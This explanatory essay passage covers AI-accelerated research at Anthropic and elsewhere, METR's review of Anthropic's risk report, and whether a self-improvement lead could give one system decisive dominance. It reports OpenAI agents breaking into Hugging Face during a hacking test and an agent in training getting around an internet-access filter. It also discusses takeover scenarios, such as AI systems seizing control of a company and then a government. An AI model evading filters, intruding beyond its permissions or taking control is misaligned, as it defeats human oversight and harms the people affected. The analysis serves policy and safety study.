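Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also has several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not reach the same conclusions.

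Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much, and he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

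Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public when METR published and might have gained from looking as if it was pulling ahead. Its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An Associated Press story on KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

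The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. Rodriguez says that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

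METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it by now. The company wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the threshold is compared with the fastest earlier rate, it is harder to reach than a doubling of the average rate, so a slow baseline would be a bigger problem for Cotra's reading than for METR's main estimate.

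In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other complaints, METR said that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR now thinks this speedup has happened.

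### Will the pace keep rising?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, that progress could soon slow down. The faster pace sustains itself only if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to offset the added difficulty of the next gain.

Suppose Anthropic stops adding staff and chips. A step is the amount of progress that used to take it two years and now takes one. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, enough to halve the pace over each step if AI's contribution stayed the same. The models also improve during each step, which raises research effort. The table shows three cases, all starting at twice the old pace.

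| Research effort after each step | Months that successive steps take |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 16, 21 |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 9.6, 7.7 |

Only the bottom row is self-sustaining acceleration. METR's measurement covers roughly the first entry in each row, where the three cases are identical.

In reality, Anthropic is still adding staff and chips, which makes the test harder to apply. A growing company could maintain a doubled pace for years even if its AI systems were in the top row of the table, because the added staff and chips would make up the difference.

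METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, so it sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. This counts against the top row, but METR has little confidence in this assessment. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Progress also continues in all three rows, so the absence of a bottleneck that would stop it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

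Cotra's third step is better evidence that the loop is strengthening. If ideas are getting harder to find and progress hasn't slowed, AI's contribution must have grown during the year, unless staff or research compute grew faster than before. But this doesn't show how fast AI's contribution grew relative to capability. Suppose AI now makes research staff ten times as productive and Anthropic's best internal model is 20 ECI points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Staff productivity would then have risen by about 12 per cent per point, which is below the rough threshold of 15 per cent. If experiments matter as much as labour, total research effort would have risen by only about 6 per cent per point.

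The most alarming forecasts assume something like the bottom row. thezvi writes that extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra writes that extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both call this kind of extrapolation "naive" and acknowledge that it could fail. To tell which row Anthropic is in, outsiders would need the same measurement again after six or twelve months, along with the growth in its staff and research compute over that time.

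### How much can AI do without people?

Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic tracks this shift with its R&D Automation Index, the source of the rise from 1 to 26 per cent that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so a model that overrates its own contribution could distort the trend.

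The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast the work gets done. If the 26 per cent that Claude led had taken no time, and the other 74 per cent had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Any speedup beyond that has to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, which agrees with what METR heard. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend and forecast that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26 per cent. Lambert's argument about the last few per cent is a reason to doubt this.

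OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute that runs coding models has grown a hundredfold. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and could, for example, have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent. OpenAI evidently believes that the agents' work is worth giving up some experiments it could have run on the same chips, but the figure doesn't show how much faster its research became.

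METR's study of the expenditure horizon comes closer to measuring results. It tests how far extra spending takes agents on heavily studied optimisation problems. These problems are a fairer test of sustained research than fresh ones would be, because people have already found the easy gains. The study can show at what level of spending agents run out of improvements they can find, as the apple-picking model predicts, and repeating it with each new AI model would show whether that level is rising. However, these problems can be scored by a computer, unlike much of AI research.

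In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are very few, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the questions. Anthropic has also trained better models since. Still, the agents failed at the open-ended part of research, which AECI hardly measures.

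This result is compatible with METR's. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Research may be able to go much faster even without those contributions from AI. If engineering takes 90 per cent of the labour in a typical project, agents that do all of it almost instantly make the researchers ten times as productive, even if the agents never choose a good research question. Ten times is Cotra's figure. If engineering takes only half the labour, the same agents can at most double the researchers' productivity, and much of Anthropic's acceleration must have another cause, such as extra compute for experiments.

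## Would a lead in self-improvement make one system dominant?

A developer that improves its models twice as fast as before gains on every rival whose pace hasn't changed. But a developer could be years ahead in AI research and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because it might depend on rented chips, paying customers and a government with an army.

The lead may not belong to the AI system, either. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, argues that the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control them. Thousands of copies of one model can, for example, work for thousands of customers with opposing interests. Grace notes that new technologies usually spread to many parties. If one company or state directs all the copies, it might become dominant. The system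 itself would be dominant only if its copies pursued common goals and people could no longer overrule them. People could lose that ability but keep the formal right to give orders, which thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, counts as having lost control.

### Why a fast takeoff might have one winner

In the simplest version of Bostrom's argument for a single winner, the leader finishes its takeoff before anyone else has begun. But the leader might also win if the takeoffs overlap. When progress accelerates, a project that starts slightly late can still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

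Bostrom thinks an AI system with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would. A human group able to take over the world might hold back because its members could defect, and because most people wouldn't accept a gamble with equal odds of ruling the world and being ruined. An AI system might face neither obstacle.

Christiano gives the opposing view in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*. Like Hanson, he expects the rest of the world to out-research any small group. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have grown a great deal since 2014. A team with the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would need to become about 200 times as productive to reach the same output.

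One reader objected that a project would only need to outproduce the world's armed forces, not the whole world. Christiano answered that a company that productive would probably lose its assets to someone with more soldiers.

### Four months at ten times the pace

Suppose a developer automates its AI research four months before a rival, which continues at the old pace until it does the same. The table shows how much progress the leader has made by the time the rival automates. The comparisons are rough and use release dates from Epoch AI's list of models.

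| Leader's new pace | Months of old-pace progress gained | Roughly the step between |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| 2 times | 8 | GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 |
| 10 times | 40 | GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |

The lead in the middle row is commercially valuable, but few people would expect it to decide a war. In the bottom row, the rival has the equivalent of GPT-4 when the leader has the equivalent of Claude Fable 5.

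If the rival then also works at ten times the old pace, it needs another four months to reach the leader's present position. The leader will advance by the same amount in that time, so the gap stays at 40 months of old-pace progress. The gap grows if the pace keeps rising. At a hundred times the old pace, a four-month delay equals more than 33 years of old-pace progress, provided there is that much left to discover.

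### Kokotajlo's two cars

Christiano has compared the future to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture and argued that one project might still dominate. In his view, at several points in the past 300 years the leading power could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years might be as decisive as a 30-year lead would have been then. He put the chance that some project would get such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

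He also answered the objection that one project can't out-innovate everyone else combined. In his model, each project can use all public ideas and its own secret ones, so the leader only needs more secrets than any other single project.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rival would need a year to find as many. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

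He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars. If it supplies 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas, the distance grows only slightly and the delay shrinks a lot.

The 40-month lead in the table assumes that none of the leader's speed-up reaches the rival. If 90 per cent of it did, the leader would work at 10 times the old pace and the rival at 9.1 times. The rival would then make up its four-month deficit in about 13 days, during which the leader would move ahead by only 4.4 months of old-pace progress. The size of the lead therefore depends as much on how much of the speed-up spreads as on how large the speed-up is.

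Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely a takeoff is shared, the less likely one project is to dominate. But he thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to dominate. One reader asked whether power depends on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. A secret that disabled an enemy's defences could be decisive even if the enemy would have discovered it five weeks later.

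### How advances spread, and how a leader can stop them

Rivals can learn from a leader in several ways, some faster than others. They hear within days that a method works. Employees who change jobs bring more detailed knowledge, including which experiments failed. But as AI systems do more of the research, employees may understand less of it and have less to take with them.

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. It can transfer much of a model's skill for far less than the original research cost, but a rival needs access to the model to do it. A leader that keeps its best model for internal use denies rivals that access.

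A rival that stole the leading model's weights would close the gap at once, because it would have a working AI researcher without having to train one. But if the leader were progressing at ten times the old pace, after one month the stolen model would be behind by what used to be ten months of progress. The rival would also need enough chips to run the model at scale.

Secrecy protects a lead against most of these channels. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff and rely on funding from investors or governments. He argued that spying and leaks wouldn't become 10 to 100 times as fast just because research did, since people would still run the companies. METR's access to unreleased models at Anthropic has already changed the understanding of that company's progress, so public releases don't fully show who is ahead.

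Secrecy costs the leader revenue, as Hanson pointed out, and it can also fail. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy. Soviet spies stole the design of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the United States, partly because it had to produce the plutonium.

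### How long do leads last now?

Public leads in AI are short. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and a typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Some of those changes in the lead are weak evidence of which developer is better at research. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each spans more than 10 points. A developer can also take the lead by releasing its next model first. Still, the frequent changes show that several developers have been close together, at least in the models they release.

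Models that anyone can download are also close behind. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can be further behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier. In cyber capabilities, which matter more in a conflict, Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at six to seven months.

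If research sped up tenfold at one developer alone, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and the usual four-month lag of open-weight models would equal more than three years.

The lags might also change. Followers have caught up while leaders sold access to their best models and published some of their methods, and while everyone hired human researchers from the same labour market. After full automation, the leader's best researchers would be copies of a model that nobody else has. But a leader that needs revenue to pay for chips may have to keep selling access, and then the old ways of catching up would still work.

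### Who has the chips?

A shortage of chips can also protect a lead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and still not meet demand. A rival that suddenly wanted twice as many chips might not find them at a reasonable price.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five American developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The unit is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip.

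| Developer | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies on figures for electrical power and spending because developers rarely disclose their chips. Its estimates are least certain for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use chips for other purposes.

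No developer had a commanding share of computing power. OpenAI had about one and a half times as much as Anthropic, a gap equal to roughly three months of growth at OpenAI's 2025 rate, when its total quadrupled. In ordinary times Anthropic could hope to catch up, and it may be doing so, since its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

In a takeoff that lasts only a few months, nobody has time to catch up by buying chips, so a 1.5-to-1 lead that reflects three months of purchases becomes fixed. This lead may not decide the outcome, because the developer with fewer chips could have better algorithms. But if both have automated their research and have equally good algorithms, the developer with more chips can run more automated researchers and more experiments.

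A leader might still obtain chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI could rent the rest, it would have about seven to ten times as much compute as before. A company with a far more productive model than anyone else's could outbid many other users.

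A developer that needed more compute would have to get the owners to agree, however. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, is also a direct competitor. A supplier could refuse to provide more compute if it feared its tenant, or a government could order it to stop supplying it. The developer with the best model may therefore be in a weaker position than the company that owns its data centres.

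Computing power is divided much less evenly between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, though they can also rent chips abroad. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, which shows how much followers can gain from good engineering and other people's discoveries. They would be in a weaker position if those discoveries stopped reaching them, or if keeping up required running millions of AI researchers.

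### From a better model to control

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. thezvi describes how each might arise. If AI can do most jobs, a country's economic power will depend largely on how many AI workers it can run, much as it depends on labour today. Military dominance might come from advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics, or cyberweapons.

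These routes differ in how much they depend on the physical world. A drone swarm needs factories, materials and energy, and soldiers have to learn to use it. A new electromagnetic weapon needs tests, which other countries might notice. Better designs and robots could shorten all this work, but someone has to build the first robots in existing factories. Cyberweapons need the least equipment, so a lead in AI research could turn into a lead in cyberattacks within days.

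Even a devastating cyberattack might not give the attacker complete dominance over a nuclear power. The attacker would have to disable nearly every missile, submarine and bomber at once, with a weapon it could never fully test on the real target. If a few warheads survived, the country could still threaten to retaliate.

Readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One argued that it could have destroyed Soviet cities and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have defeated it.

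Others cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Disease and local allies contributed greatly to the conquest, but Kokotajlo thinks this makes the comparison more apt. An AI system could also recruit existing factions, and might win a war between people while appearing only to advise one side. In his review, he imagines a company's AI systems taking control of it, and the company then gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism. This would not require new factories, because the government already has an army.

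An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still be poor at tasks such as diplomacy or military logistics, where practice is slow and mistakes can do serious harm. Skill at training models doesn't obviously carry over to these tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI improves at finding algorithms but not at other work.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of how long a leader needs. One AI system prepares an attack as soon as it can, and a later one prepares a defence. The first ends up alone if:

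attack time < lag + defence time

The length of the takeoff does not affect the result, because both systems go through it. This seems to contradict Bostrom, but a faster takeoff might also produce systems that plan faster. The table shows three made-up cases with a lag of four months.

| Case | Attack time | Lag + defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow planning | 12 months | 4 + 6 = 10 months | Both survive |
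| Attack and defence ten times as fast | 1.2 months | 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 months | The first system wins |
| Same, but the attack needs 9 months of construction that AI can't shorten | 9.3 months | 4.6 months | Both survive |

Faster planning helps the leader because it shortens the attack without shortening the lag. Slow physical work protects the rival, unless the rival's defence also needs construction. The model leaves out a great deal, including any third system, failed attacks on undefended rivals, bargaining, and action by governments, which might intervene before either system was ready.

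### Would rival states sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that rivals would act against a state that seemed close to dominance through AI. They could disrupt its project with cyberattacks or, in the last resort, missile strikes on its data centres. Because every major power knows this, none can safely try to pull far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

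If they are right, a large technical lead could make its owner less secure. Rivals would have a reason to attack as soon as they believed that superintelligence would be decisive, even if the belief was false.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. A software intelligence explosion could take place on existing chips and look from outside like ordinary training, so rivals would have to decide on doubtful evidence how much progress justified sabotage. Sabotage might only cause a delay, especially if the leader had copied its models to several sites, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a nuclear war.

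A faster takeoff would make it harder for states to respond in time. If a state needed three months to detect a takeoff, agree on a response and carry it out, a leader working at ten times the old pace would make two and a half years of progress in that time. MAIM is therefore most credible if the takeoff lasts years, or if states prepare long beforehand and watch each other closely.

Kokotajlo now favours openness between rivals. *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote and which a Lawfare podcast discusses, proposes delaying superintelligence and imagines the United States and China making their AI research highly transparent to each other. Each could then see that the other wasn't racing ahead, without relying on spies or threats. The plan requires both governments to trust the inspections and to agree to them before either side believes it is winning.

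### How quickly did developers slow down in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. About five weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. Five weeks is quick for a large organisation, but if AI progress were ten times faster, five weeks would bring almost a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

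The next response was faster. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access, and by 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). A developer monitoring its own systems can evidently act within days.

Neither pause applied to other developers. Anthropic had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer, but it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A company that pauses alone also loses more progress as research speeds up. A leader working at ten times the old pace gives up 20 weeks of old-pace progress in a two-week pause, while a rival at the old pace gains only two weeks. The leader would stay ahead if its lead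 is large, but it could lose that lead if another developer is moving just as fast.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Evaluators could reveal a secret lead, but their presence doesn't slow development. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

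Governments also responded within weeks, with measures that did not limit the pace of research. The United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents on 25 September. Four days later, six American technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same week, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

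Ord suggests stronger measures, such as limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. He worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones cause. A monthly limit would also make dominance less likely, because developers below the limit could keep catching up while the leader waited. The limit would have to cover models that companies use only internally, since a leader could otherwise use them to build up its advantage.
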